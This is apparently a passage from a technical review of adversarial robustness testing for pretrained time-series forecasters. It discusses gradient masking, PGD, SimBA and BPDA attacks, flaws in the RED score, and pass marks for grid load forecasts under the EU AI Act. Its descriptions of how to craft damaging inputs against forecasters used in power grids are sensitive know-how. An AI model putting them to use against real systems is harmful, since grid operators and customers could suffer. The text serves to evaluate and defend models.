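The wavelet basis damaged the forecasts most, followed by points and then cosines. A likely reason is that a wavelet can change many neighbouring readings in one query and still concentrate on the recent part of the context, where the forecasts were most sensitive, whereas a cosine spreads its change across the whole context.

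This spread also conflicts with a limit on how many readings may change. Zhang and colleagues use r for both the share of readings that may change and the share of cosine frequencies the search keeps. They also give no step size for SimBA. It is therefore unclear whether SimBA and PGD faced the same limits when r was below 1.

Query-only attacks also threaten forecasters built on language models. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) developed a targeted attack on these forecasters that uses gradient-free, black-box optimisation.

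### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking occurs when harmful changes to the input exist, but the gradient is too weak or misleading for an attack to find them. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) includes unintentional cases in its definition and uses a staircase function as an example. Like that function, the binning in the first Chronos is flat between jumps.

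*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways defences produce this effect, and features of ordinary forecasting models could do the same. An operation without a usable slope, such as binning, can shatter the gradient. Randomness, such as Chronos's sampling of possible futures, can make the gradient noisy. When a network's output repeatedly becomes its next input, as in step-by-step decoding, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

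Gradient masking has misled many researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on it.

Carlini and colleagues give several signs that an attack has missed the worst input. The most useful here is a gradient-free attack that does more damage than a gradient-based one. An attacker with the model's weights can also run every black-box attack, so the best white-box attack must do at least as much damage as the best black-box attack. Other signs are a single-step attack that does more damage than a repeated one, random noise that causes failures the gradient attack missed, and damage that falls as the budget grows.

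Another sign of a faulty search is an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. Without that limit, an attack on a classifier should bring accuracy to zero. Forecast error has no natural maximum, so forecasters need a different test. An unlimited attacker could replace the context with any other series, so a targeted attack should be able to produce any forecast the model makes for another input.

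### Time-MoE under PGD and SimBA

The main warning sign appears in the scores of Time-MoE, the mixture-of-experts model. The table gives these scores, taken from Zhang and colleagues, as RED. This is the rise in error divided by the clean error, averaged over 16 budgets, so a score of 0.80 means that the error rose by 80% on average.

| Dataset | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
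| Seattle road traffic | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Cloud service monitoring | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Electricity | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Electrical transformers (ETT1) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Sales | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Weather | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Solar power | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| US births | 0.81 | 1.60 |

SimBA did more damage on all eight datasets, by factors from 1.6 to 10. PGD did more damage than SimBA on every dataset with TimesFM and UniTS, and on seven of the eight with Moirai, so the PGD code probably worked in general. (These figures come from the paper's first version, of May 2025, which Zhang and colleagues revised that December.)

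Zhang and colleagues suggest that Time-MoE's routing disrupts gradient flow, and they list such sparsity among the designs that may improve robustness. For each token, a router scores the experts and activates only a few. The gradient measures how the forecast changes while the same experts stay active, but it doesn't capture the jump when a changed reading activates different ones.

If this explanation is right, the routing causes gradient masking, which makes harmful changes harder to find with PGD but doesn't remove them. SimBA found some of them anyway. A white-box attacker can also run SimBA and so can cause at least the 80% rise seen on ETT1, which means the 20% rise from PGD is not evidence of safety.

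A model can have both masked gradients and some real robustness. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) infers both when a defence does very well against white-box attacks and fairly well against black-box ones. Time-MoE's results give little evidence of real robustness. The black-box attack SimBA did more damage to Time-MoE than to UniTS on all eight datasets, and more than to Moirai on seven. Neither UniTS nor Moirai uses a mixture of experts.

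Masking is the most likely explanation, but the published results don't rule out others. Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix that PGD is consistently the strongest attack when every reading may change by 0.5. If that includes Time-MoE, SimBA's advantage comes from other budgets, perhaps those with r below 1, where SimBA may have had more freedom.

The gradient could also have failed outside the router. Time-MoE feeds its early forecasts back as input for later ones, so the gradient for a long forecast may have to pass through the network more than once. The scaling step is another possible cause, because the software may treat the window's mean and standard deviation as constants when it computes gradients and so miss how each reading changes them.

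A tester could check the router by recording which experts the clean input activates, keeping that choice fixed during the search, and then running the altered input through the normal model. If PGD does much more damage this way, switching between experts had been hindering the search. Comparing Moirai with its sparse relative, *Moirai-MoE*, would also help, although the two differ in other ways, such as Moirai-MoE not grouping data manually.

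Research on image and video models suggests that attacks should target the router as well as the experts. *Robust Mixture of Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) treats the robustness of the router and that of the experts as separate properties, and reports that ordinary adversarial training fails on such networks. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles’ Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that attacking both parts together does much more damage. For Time-MoE, such an attack would add a term to g that rewards changes in the choice of experts. Sparse routing shouldn't count as a protection for forecasting models until someone has run this attack.

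### Attacking models with binned inputs

Binning kept Zhang and colleagues from running gradient attacks on Chronos and TabPFN-TS, but it doesn't rule such attacks out. For operations without a usable gradient, Carlini and colleagues recommend backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The tester runs the unmodified model to get the forecast, but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

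In the first Chronos, each bin is represented inside the network by a learned vector. Suppose a scaled reading of 1.125 falls between neighbouring bins centred at 1.12 and 1.13. For the gradient only, the tester can treat the vector as moving in a straight line from the first bin's vector to the second's as the reading rises. The slope is the difference between the two vectors divided by 0.01. If the scale is 400 megawatts, the bins are 4 megawatts apart, so a budget of 12.5 megawatts lets a reading cross about three bins in either direction.

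The tester can similarly replace sampling with the mean of each predicted distribution, because a randomly drawn value has no useful slope. For later hours, the tester can supply the clean forecast as the preceding values, so that a single pass gives the distributions for the whole horizon. These shortcuts only guide the search, and the score must come from the original model with its binning and sampling in place.

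Networks with coarse internal values have misled testers before. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, describes work by Galloway and colleagues on binarised networks, which mask gradients more strongly than full-precision networks and can look more robust for that reason alone. Gradient attacks are certainly feasible on TabPFN, the tabular model underlying TabPFN-TS, since Scholten used FGSM and PGD on version 2 in a student thesis at Leiden University. To attack TabPFN-TS, a tester would also have to pass the gradient through the steps it adds to prepare the series.

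A tester can also craft the changes on a similar model that has a usable gradient, then test them on the binned model. Chronos-2 takes continuous patches, so it could serve as the source for an attack on the first Chronos. Su and colleagues found that their attack, which pools gradients from overlapping windows, transferred to another model better than standard attacks did, even without the rule that each reading has a single change.

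The SimBA scores for Chronos and TabPFN-TS are lower bounds, and nobody knows how far they lie below the worst case. For TimesFM on the electricity data, SimBA gave a RED of 1.45, while PGD, a gradient attack, gave 27.25. Testers using only SimBA would have missed almost all of that damage.

Sampling may also have weakened SimBA's attack on Chronos. SimBA keeps a step if the new forecast is further from the reference, but with Chronos that difference may come only from sampling. Suppose a forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 in standardised units. The median of 100 samples then varies by about 0.06 from run to run, while a change of 0.05 to one reading moves the averaging forecaster by only 0.0004. SimBA would then keep or reject steps almost at random. Using the same random seed for both runs or averaging over more samples reduces the problem. Carlini and colleagues advise first checking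 that the attack works with the randomness fixed.

### Checks a search should pass

A tester can start with a model whose worst case can be calculated. If each reading can change by at most 0.5, PGD with a random start should move the averaging forecaster's forecast by 0.5. A search that starts from the unchanged input may find no change, and ZOO with 500 queries and steps of 0.05 would move the forecast by at most 0.15.

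On the real model, a tester should double the number of steps from 300 to 600 and see whether the damage grows. If it does, the 300-step search had not finished. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The tester should then repeat the search from at least ten random starts and keep the most harmful result for each window.

Comparing budgets gives another check on the search, which here maximises the distance from the clean forecast. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the greatest possible distance can't fall as the budget grows. If the distance found does fall, the search has missed a better change. Starting each search from the best change found at the previous budget prevents such a drop. Error against the true future can still fall when the search works properly, because the clean forecast was already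 somewhat wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report that larger budgets sometimes left targeted forecasts further from the target, which they attribute to oversteering. An attacker does not have to use the whole budget, so this is a failure of the search and not evidence that the model is robust. Some targeted results are harder to explain. For example, SimBA keeps only steps that bring the forecast closer to the target, yet when the target shifted one quarter of UniTS's forecast, the reported distance to it grew by about five times its starting value. Measuring distance differently in the search and in the score could explain a small increase, but is unlikely to explain one this large. Anyone reusing the protocol should compare each result with the result for the unperturbed input.

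If a model standardises each input window, a simple calculation can show that a search has failed. Adding the same amount to every reading raises the window's mean by that amount and leaves the standardised values unchanged, so every forecast rises by the same amount. If all readings are shifted up by ε or down by ε, the worse of the two shifts must give a mean absolute error of at least ε. With a limit of 50 megawatts, for example, a forecast that was off by 20 on average must be off by at least 50 after the worse shift. If the error under an attack that may change every reading is smaller than this, the search has failed. According to Zhang and colleagues, all four models they attacked with PGD standardise their input in this way. For Time-MoE, this check could expose a failed PGD search, provided the scaling is part of the function under attack.

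The tester should also combine attacks that work in different ways. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) used AutoAttack, a package for image classifiers that runs several gradient attacks and a gradient-free one. Running both PGD and the repeated version of FGSM adds little over running one of them, because they are almost the same method. A better set is PGD, SimBA with a realistic number of queries, inputs crafted on another model, and plain random noise.

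The score should use the most harmful result for each window. Suppose PGD adds 10 megawatts of error in one window and 50 in another, while SimBA adds 40 and 20. Each attack averages 30 megawatts, but an attacker who uses the more harmful one in each window averages 45.

A plot of the loss against the attack budget can show whether the gradient is useful near the clean input. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses this plot for a single-step attack and treats a linear rise as a sign that the gradient is informative. For a forecaster, the plot should show the absolute distance from the clean forecast, because the squared distance curves upwards even when the gradient is perfect. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), the loss of an undefended classifier should rise quickly along the gradient and stay high.

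Passing these checks doesn't prove that the search found the worst case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that a popular list of five signs misses some cases of masking in defences that add random noise. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist mechanically and put most weight on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular model. To attack a forecasting model this way, the tester works out which part could be blocking the search, such as the binning, router, sampling or scaling, and builds an attack that gets past it.

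## How damage is scored and where a pass mark could lie

After a search produces an altered series and a changed forecast, the tester has to express the damage as a number. Two reasonable measures can rank the same models in opposite orders after the same attack.

### Relative Error Deviation

Zhang and colleagues define Relative Error Deviation (RED), the score in the Time-MoE comparison, separately for the two kinds of attack:

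$$\text{RED} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{E_{\text{adv}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}} + \eta} & \text{untargeted} \\[2ex] \dfrac{E_{\text{clean}} - E_{\text{adv}}}{E_{\text{clean}} + \eta} & \text{targeted} \end{cases}$$

E is the distance between a forecast and a reference sequence, usually the NMAE. The tiny constant η only prevents division by zero. If an untargeted attack raises a model's NMAE from 0.02 to 0.10, RED is 0.08 / 0.02 = 4, which means the error is five times what it was.

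In a targeted attack, the reference is the attacker's target, and the numerator changes sign so that a higher score still means a more successful attack. An attack that reduces the forecast's distance to the target from 0.50 to 0.20 has a RED of 0.6. An exact hit gives 1, the highest possible targeted score, whereas untargeted scores have no upper limit. The two scales differ too much to be averaged or ranked together, although Zhang and colleagues present RED as one measure for both kinds of attack.

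A targeted attack can succeed and still have a negative RED. Suppose an intruder in the grid operator's feed wants to raise the evening peak hour of a four-hour forecast by 60 megawatts and leave the other three hours unchanged. The clean forecast is then 15 megawatts from the target on average. His altered input raises the peak hour by exactly 60 megawatts but moves each of the other hours by 25, so the average distance grows to 18.75 and RED is −0.25. If he only cared about the peak, he has succeeded. Zhang and colleagues conclude from low RED scores of this kind that local targets are harder to hit than changes to the whole forecast. That may be true, but a tester should score the targeted hours separately before drawing that conclusion.

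### The reference for untargeted scores

The published algorithm contains a mistake, or at least an omission. Its untargeted search uses the model's own clean forecast as the reference, and it passes that same reference to the RED calculation. The error before the attack is then zero, so RED would be the attacked forecast's distance from the clean one divided by η alone. A distance of 0.1 would score 100 with η = 0.001 and 10 million with η = 10⁻⁸.

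The reported scores can't have come from that calculation, because the score for UniTS on US births is −0.01 and a distance that starts at zero can't fall. Zhang and colleagues also describe errors up to 50 times the clean level, which makes sense only if the clean error is above zero. They presumably measured both the clean and the attacked errors against the true values. Anyone who wants to reproduce the scores should confirm this in the code or in Zhang and colleagues' December 2025 revision. New code should use the clean forecast to guide the search and the true values to calculate the score.

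### Why accurate models get high scores

A second model's NMAE rises from 0.40 to 0.80 under attack, which gives a RED of 1. By this measure it is four times as robust as the first model, whose NMAE rose from 0.02 to 0.10. But the first model's forecast under attack is still four times as accurate as the second model's clean forecast. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RED may overstate an attack's effect when the clean error is very low.

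The bias is built into the arithmetic. Let D be the distance between the attacked and clean forecasts, with the same divisor as the NMAE. Ignoring η, the error against the true values must then satisfy

$$\frac{|D - E_{\text{clean}}|}{E_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \;\le\; \text{RED} \;\le\; \frac{D}{E_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose an attack moves both models' forecasts by the same amount, D = 0.30. The model with a clean error of 0.02 must score between 13 and 15, and the model with a clean error of 0.40 can't score above 0.75. D is worth reporting as well as RED because it directly measures how far the attacker moved the forecast.

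The same thing happens in the published results. On cloud-monitoring data, the gradient attack gave UniTS a RED of 0.43 and Time-MoE a RED of 0.22. UniTS started from the lower clean error, 1.04 against 1.22, and multiplying out gives both models an attacked NMAE of about 1.49. Comparisons between domains suffer more. TimesFM's RED was 30.28 on US births and 14.59 on the cloud data, so the births forecasts look twice as badly hit. But the clean errors were 0.02 and 0.91, which means that the NMAE rose by roughly 0.6 on births and roughly 13 on cloud data. (These products are approximate, because the published figures are rounded averages.)

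Zhang and colleagues suggest that high clean error explains why, in their results, the larger TimesFM appears robust and most long forecasts have lower RED. Leakage of test data into the pretraining data would have the opposite effect, lowering clean error and so raising RED.

Computing RED for each window and then averaging makes the problem worse. If two windows have clean errors of 0.01 and 0.50, and an attack adds 0.10 to each, their REDs are 10 and 0.2, with a mean of 5.1. That mean comes almost entirely from the first window, where the forecast was nearly perfect. Dividing the total added error by the total clean error gives 0.39. A tester who reports RED at all should calculate it from the totals and print the clean and attacked errors next to it.

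### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots absolute error against the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues add such curves to make up for RED's weakness at low clean errors. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a software library for testing image models, similarly recommends measuring performance as a function of the attacker's effort. Effort can be the size of the changes or the number of queries. For a closed forecasting service, a curve over queries may be more useful, since the service can limit queries or charge for them.

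The table gives invented NMAEs for two models at budgets measured in standard deviations of the load.

| Model | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1 | Mean under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

A and B have the same mean attacked error, but their average REDs are 2.5 and 0.75, so a ranking by RED would favour B. If the operator thinks an intruder could change readings by at most a quarter of a standard deviation, A is the better choice, with less than half of B's error. B is safer only against changes so large that somebody would probably notice them.

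An average over budgets also depends on which budgets the tester includes. Adding ε = 2 would probably make model A look much worse. The same caution applies to the 16-budget averages of Zhang and colleagues.

A curve also shows the smallest tested budget at which the error exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.10, B fails at 0.25, while A passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.75. The operator can compare that budget with what an intruder could realistically do, which isn't possible with a RED of 2.5.

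When the tester has only one series, the increase in absolute error, in megawatts, is easier to use than any ratio because the tester can compare it with the operator's spare capacity. But an increase of 30 megawatts means little without the clean error, because the operator has to handle the sum of the two.

### Bad hours and narrow distributions

Averaging error over the forecast horizon can hide a very large error in a single hour. An attack that adds 10 megawatts of error to each of 48 hours raises the mean absolute error by 10 megawatts. So does an attack that adds 480 megawatts to one hour, but in that case the operator may face a blackout. The root mean squared error differs between the two cases. If the clean forecast was perfect, it would rise to 10 megawatts in the first and about 69 in the second. Reporting the error in the worst hour, or the 99th percentile of the hourly errors,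 shows the difference more directly.

Zhang and colleagues report a normalised root mean squared error for clean forecasts, but the figures for Moirai and TabPFN-TS look wrong. They equal the NMAE to two decimal places on all eight datasets. The two measures can agree in a window only if every hour's error has the same size, which doesn't happen in real forecasts. One column was probably copied into the other, and it isn't clear which, so the clean errors of these two models need checking before anyone converts their REDs into absolute errors.

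All of these measures miss an attack that narrows a forecast distribution and leaves its median alone. Suppose a model forecasts an hour's load as a normal distribution with a median of 500 megawatts and a standard deviation of 30, and the true load is 530. The middle 80% of the forecast runs from 462 to 538 and contains the true load. An attack then shrinks the standard deviation to 5 without moving the median. The absolute error of the median stays at 30, but the 80% range narrows to 494 to 506, which excludes the true load, and the CRPS rises from about 18 to 27 megawatts.

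Zhang and colleagues recomputed RED with the CRPS and found largely the same ranking of models as with the NMAE. Part of this agreement is automatic, because Time-MoE and UniTS return point forecasts, which score identically on both measures. For the models that return distributions, attacks aimed at the forecast's value did similar damage by both measures. These attacks are not specifically designed to narrow a distribution. Testing whether an attacker could narrow one requires a search that maximises the CRPS itself or pushes down an upper quantile.

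A tester should also check calibration, which is how closely stated frequencies match actual ones. Over many windows, about 80% of the true values should fall inside the 80% ranges. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined the calibration of five recent TSFMs and two competing baselines. Checking calibration before and after an attack would show an operator whether the stated ranges can still be used to make decisions about reserves.

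### Controls for a fair comparison

A score for one model under one attack means little without a comparison. The table lists the controls needed to make one.

| Control | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|
| Clean error | A poor forecaster looks robust because it has little accuracy to lose |
| Checkpoint version | Readers apply a result to a later release with a different design |
| Context length | A longer context gives the attacker more readings to alter |
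| Horizon | Longer forecasts look robust because their clean error is higher |
| Normalisation | Models face unequal budgets, or report errors on different scales |
| Random noise of equal size | Ordinary sensitivity to noise passes for the work of the attack |
| Simple seasonal forecast | A tester approves a model that does worse than repeating yesterday |
| Small model trained on the target data | Pretraining gets the blame for a weakness of neural forecasters in general |
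| Repeated runs and confidence intervals | A chance difference passes for a ranking |

A low RED is no reason to choose a model whose clean forecasts are too inaccurate to use, so clean error comes first. A forecast of zero at every step has an NMAE of exactly 1. On the cloud data, Chronos, Time-MoE and UniTS had clean NMAEs of 1.16, 1.22 and 1.04, so all three did worse than a forecast of zero even without an attack. This fits with *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which found that many well-known pretrained models fail to give meaningful or accurate zero-shot forecasts on such data.

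The effects of context length and horizon are easy to confuse with those of other settings. Zhang and colleagues found that lengthening the context from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under their gradient attack more than sevenfold. But they kept r at 0.5, so the attacker could alter 64 readings in the short context and 256 in the long one. A second run with the number of altered readings held at 64 would separate the effect of the longer context from that of the larger attack. Their comparison of horizons has a similar flaw, since the short forecasts used 128 past readings and the longer ones 256. Models also differ in their usual context length. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) lists contexts from 256 readings for one pretrained model to 1,024 for another. A common context of 128 treats the models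 equally but may not be how anyone would run them. It is best to report results for both a common context length and each model's usual one.

The noise control should change the same readings as the attack and by the same amount, up or down at random. Noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε would be too weak a comparison, because its typical change is only 58% of ε. When Liu and colleagues tested TimeGPT and several forecasters built on language models, attacks did far more damage than noise. The ratio of attack damage to noise damage also helps show what the operator should guard against. If an attack adds 30 megawatts of error and equal noise adds 25, the model is sensitive to bad data in general, and the operator should worry about faulty meters as much as about intruders.

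A simple seasonal forecast repeats the last 24 hours, so its worst-case error can be calculated without searching for an attack. If an attacker can change each reading by at most 12.5 megawatts, each hour of the forecast can move by at most 12.5 megawatts. Suppose the forecast's clean error is 25 megawatts. Its error under attack is then at most 37.5. A pretrained model whose error rises from 12 to 45 is about twice as accurate on a normal day but worse under attack. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman recommends weighing total cost as well as error, because well-implemented statistical methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing are cheap, fast and easy to explain. Being able to calculate the worst case is a further argument for the simplest statistical methods.

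Comparing the pretrained model with the small trained model tests whether the weakness comes from pretraining. For electricity, Za'ter and Hodge provide a suitable set of models. They compare five pretrained models, including TimesFM and a version of Chronos, with three transformers and two older kinds of network trained only on load, wind and solar data from the Texas grid. Their benchmark measures ordinary accuracy, but anyone could run the same attacks on both groups. If the small models are as fragile, replacing the pretrained model with one of them would not improve robustness.

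Confidence intervals matter most on the small datasets. Zhang and colleagues give single values without intervals in their tables, and the score for US births rests on 36 windows cut from one series. If RED varied between windows with a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval would extend about half a point on either side of the mean. The true uncertainty would probably be larger, because windows from the same series resemble one another. With many series, a tester can resample whole series at random, recompute the score each time, and use the spread of those scores to estimate the interval. All models should use the same resampled series, so that an unusually difficult one doesn't count against only some of them. Where the model or the search involves chance, the tester also has to run the whole attack several times.

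### The cost of a wrong forecast

None of these measures accounts for what the operator does with the forecast. In a hypothetical hour with a load of 500 megawatts, if the forecast is too low, the operator has to buy the missing energy at short notice for an extra €100 per megawatt-hour. If the forecast is too high, the operator sells the surplus at a loss of €20 per megawatt-hour.

| Forecast | Error | RED | Cost |
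|---|---|---|---|
| 490 MW (clean) | 10 MW too low | – | €1,000 |
| 440 MW (attacked) | 60 MW too low | 5 | €6,000 |
| 560 MW (attacked) | 60 MW too high | 5 | €1,200 |

Both attacks have a RED of 5, but the first adds €5,000 to the cost and the second adds €200. The probabilistic scores can capture this difference. With these prices, the cost is 120 times the pinball loss at the quantile

$$\tau = \frac{100}{100 + 20} \approx 0.83$$

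An operator who wants the lowest expected cost should therefore plan for the 83rd percentile of the forecast, and a tester should measure how far an attack can push that percentile down.

Costs can also jump. Suppose the operator can buy at most 50 megawatts at short notice and must cut off customers to cover any further shortfall, at a cost of €5,000 per megawatt-hour. A forecast of 450 megawatts has a RED of 4 and costs €5,000, while a forecast of 440 megawatts has a RED of 5 and costs €55,000. An attacker who aims outside the operator's tolerance band would look for such a jump.

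Shi and colleagues name erroneous market orders and needless load shedding as possible results of an attack on demand forecasts. But the results they highlight for their defence are detection rates, the closeness of repaired inputs to clean ones, and processing time, none of which measures harm to the grid. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) altered the temperature data that load forecasters use and analysed the effects on grid operation, including load shedding and higher dispatch costs. Their forecasters were not pretrained foundation models, but the method would work for those models too. The tester feeds the clean and the attacked forecasts into the same simulation of the grid's scheduling and compares the resulting costs.

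Za'ter and Hodge cite studies in which modestly better wind and solar forecasts reduced the cost of running a power system. Estimating the cost of an attack by multiplying the saving per percentage point by the forecast error the attack adds would be a mistake, because ordinary errors mostly stay within the range that reserves can cover, and an attacker will try to push errors outside it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

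Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets robustness rules for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Such a system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout its life. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the provider can use backups and other fail-safe measures to achieve this. It must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter its outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples, among other threats.

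Most forecasting, such as predicting shop sales or page views, isn't a high-risk use and falls outside these rules. The Act's list does include AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A load forecast that only guides the next day's purchases is probably not a safety component. One that automatically triggers load shedding is much more likely to be one, and there will be disputes about the cases in between. The rules can also cover forecasts inside medical devices or in systems that judge a person's creditworthiness. The duties fall mainly on whoever provides the finished high-risk system, so a company that builds a grid-control product around TimesFM can't assume that Google has done the testing for it.

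These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports these dates.

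Article 15 sets no numerical limit. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write detailed standards for high-risk systems. No published standard appears to set a maximum error for a forecast under attack. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, describes how to use formal methods to prove that a network has a given property, but users must choose the property and the limit. A single limit for every domain would make little sense, since a 5% error could be harmless for a retailer but serious for a power grid.

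### Setting a pass mark

The limit therefore has to come from the decision that depends on the forecast. RED is unsuitable for setting it, because a rule that RED must stay below 1 would reject a model whose NMAE rises from 0.02 to 0.05 and accept one whose NMAE rises from 0.40 to 0.79.

The hypothetical operator could base a pass mark on the 50 megawatts available at short notice and an attack budget of 12.5 megawatts, the amount by which an intruder might plausibly change a reading. A reasonable rule would let the forecast fall more than 50 megawatts below the true load in at most 1% of windows under attacks within that budget. This should include windows where the clean forecast already fails, because the operator pays for those too. A second condition could require the model's average cost under attack to stay below that of the seasonal forecast when both are attacked with the same budget.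 Both conditions depend on the guess about what an intruder could do, so the test report should also give results at larger budgets.

Showing a failure rate below 1% takes a lot of data. If the tester attacks n independent windows and none fails, the rate is below p with 95% confidence when

$$(1 - p)^n \le 0.05$$

For p = 0.01, n is about 300. Zero failures in 36 windows, the number used for the births score, would only show that the failure rate is below about 8%.

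However many windows the tester uses, a model can pass because the search missed a damaging input. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which tests a classifier used to align equipment in a particle accelerator, therefore treats accuracy under attack as an optimistic upper bound. To avoid counting false failures, the study also converts every altered input back into the form of the original signal and counts a failure only if the change is still within the limits and still changes the deployed system's output. The operator would similarly write the altered readings out in megawatts, round them as the meters would, and run them through the whole forecasting service before counting a failure.

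## What attacks on six pretrained forecasters found

Zhang and colleagues attacked six pretrained forecasters on eight datasets. Every model became less accurate, but by very different amounts. A gradient attack multiplied TimesFM's error by up to 50 and raised UniTS's error by 6% to 146%.

### How the study worked

The datasets come from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark for forecasting models.

| Dataset | Subject | Series | Time between readings |
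|---|---|---|---|
| Loop Seattle | Road traffic | 323 | 5 minutes, 1 hour |
| BizITObs-L2C | Cloud service monitoring | 1, with 7 channels | 5 minutes, 1 hour |
| Electricity | Electricity load | 370 | 15 minutes, 1 hour |
| ETT1 | Electrical transformers | 1, with 7 channels | 15 minutes, 1 hour |
| Hierarchical Sales | Shop sales | 118 | 1 day, 1 week |
| Jena Weather | Weather | 1, with 21 channels | 10 minutes, 1 hour |
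| Solar | Solar power | 137 | 10 minutes, 1 hour |
| US Births | Births | 1 | 1 day, 1 week, 1 month |

Each model received 128 past values as context and forecast the next 48, or between 8 and 30 for sales and births. That context covers more than five days of hourly data, but only about 21 hours of ten-minute data and less than 11 hours of five-minute data. In the finer-grained traffic, cloud, weather and solar tests, it was therefore too short to include a repeat of the daily cycle.

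Zhang and colleagues kept the released weights frozen. They ran PGD on the four models they considered open to gradient attacks, and SimBA, which needs only queries, on all six. Each score is an average over 16 budgets, with ε and r each ranging from 0.25 to 1. They didn't attack a simple statistical method or a small network trained on the target data, so the results can be used to rank pretrained models but not to determine whether pretraining makes a forecaster more fragile.

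### Damage from untargeted attacks

The table gives RED scores, where 1 means the error doubled. In each cell, the PGD score comes first and the SimBA score second.

| Dataset | TimesFM | Time-MoE | UniTS | Moirai | Chronos | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop Seattle | 27.45 / 0.96 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.34 / 0.01 | 1.61 / 0.44 | – / 0.15 | – / 0.84 |
| BizITObs-L2C | 14.59 / 1.47 | 0.22 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.13 | 0.35 / 0.39 | – / 0.20 | – / 0.52 |
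| Electricity | 27.25 / 1.45 | 0.19 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.06 | – / 0.05 | – / 0.53 |
| ETT1 | 32.45 / 1.66 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.06 | 1.63 / 0.63 | – / 0.50 | – / 1.36 |
| Hierarchical Sales | 45.28 / 3.99 | 0.08 / 0.71 | 1.46 / 0.23 | 1.16 / 0.40 | – / 0.58 | – / 2.17 |
| Jena Weather | 38.32 / 2.19 | 0.04 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.13 | – / 0.19 | – / 1.25 |
| Solar | 48.79 / 3.03 | 0.65 / 1.43 | 0.34 / 0.06 | 1.05 / 0.72 | – / 0.63 | – / 1.64 |
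| US Births | 30.28 / 3.16 | 0.81 / 1.60 | 0.06 / −0.01 | 0.59 / 0.39 | – / 1.11 | – / 2.50 |

TimesFM has the highest score on every dataset under both attacks. On the electricity data, its clean NMAE was 0.27 and its RED under PGD was 27.25, which implies an error under attack of about

$$0.27 \times (1 + 27.25) \approx 7.6$$

This figure is only approximate. Rounding in the clean error alone allows anything from about 7.5 to 7.8, and the product of two averages needn't equal the average error. It also isn't an estimate for any single budget, since the mildest attack probably did much less damage and the strongest much more.

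For the grid operator, whose load averages 400 megawatts, an NMAE of 7.6 means an average error of about 3,050 megawatts. The load's standard deviation is 50 megawatts, so the attack would have moved the forecast by about 60 standard deviations without changing any reading by more than one. No operator would act on such a forecast. If the software limited every forecast to between 0 and 800 megawatts, the NMAE could not exceed about 1.1, and RED would be at most about 3. The forecast would still be useless, but this range check would remove the errors that account for most of the TimesFM score.

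Zhang and colleagues call the TimesFM result surprising and don't explain it. Part of the gap may come from how well the search worked on each model. Averaged over the eight datasets, TimesFM's RED under PGD was 36 times Moirai's (33.1 against 0.92). Under SimBA, which doesn't depend on gradients, it was less than six times Moirai's (2.24 against 0.40). TimesFM is probably more fragile than Moirai, but PGD may have missed much of the possible damage to Moirai.

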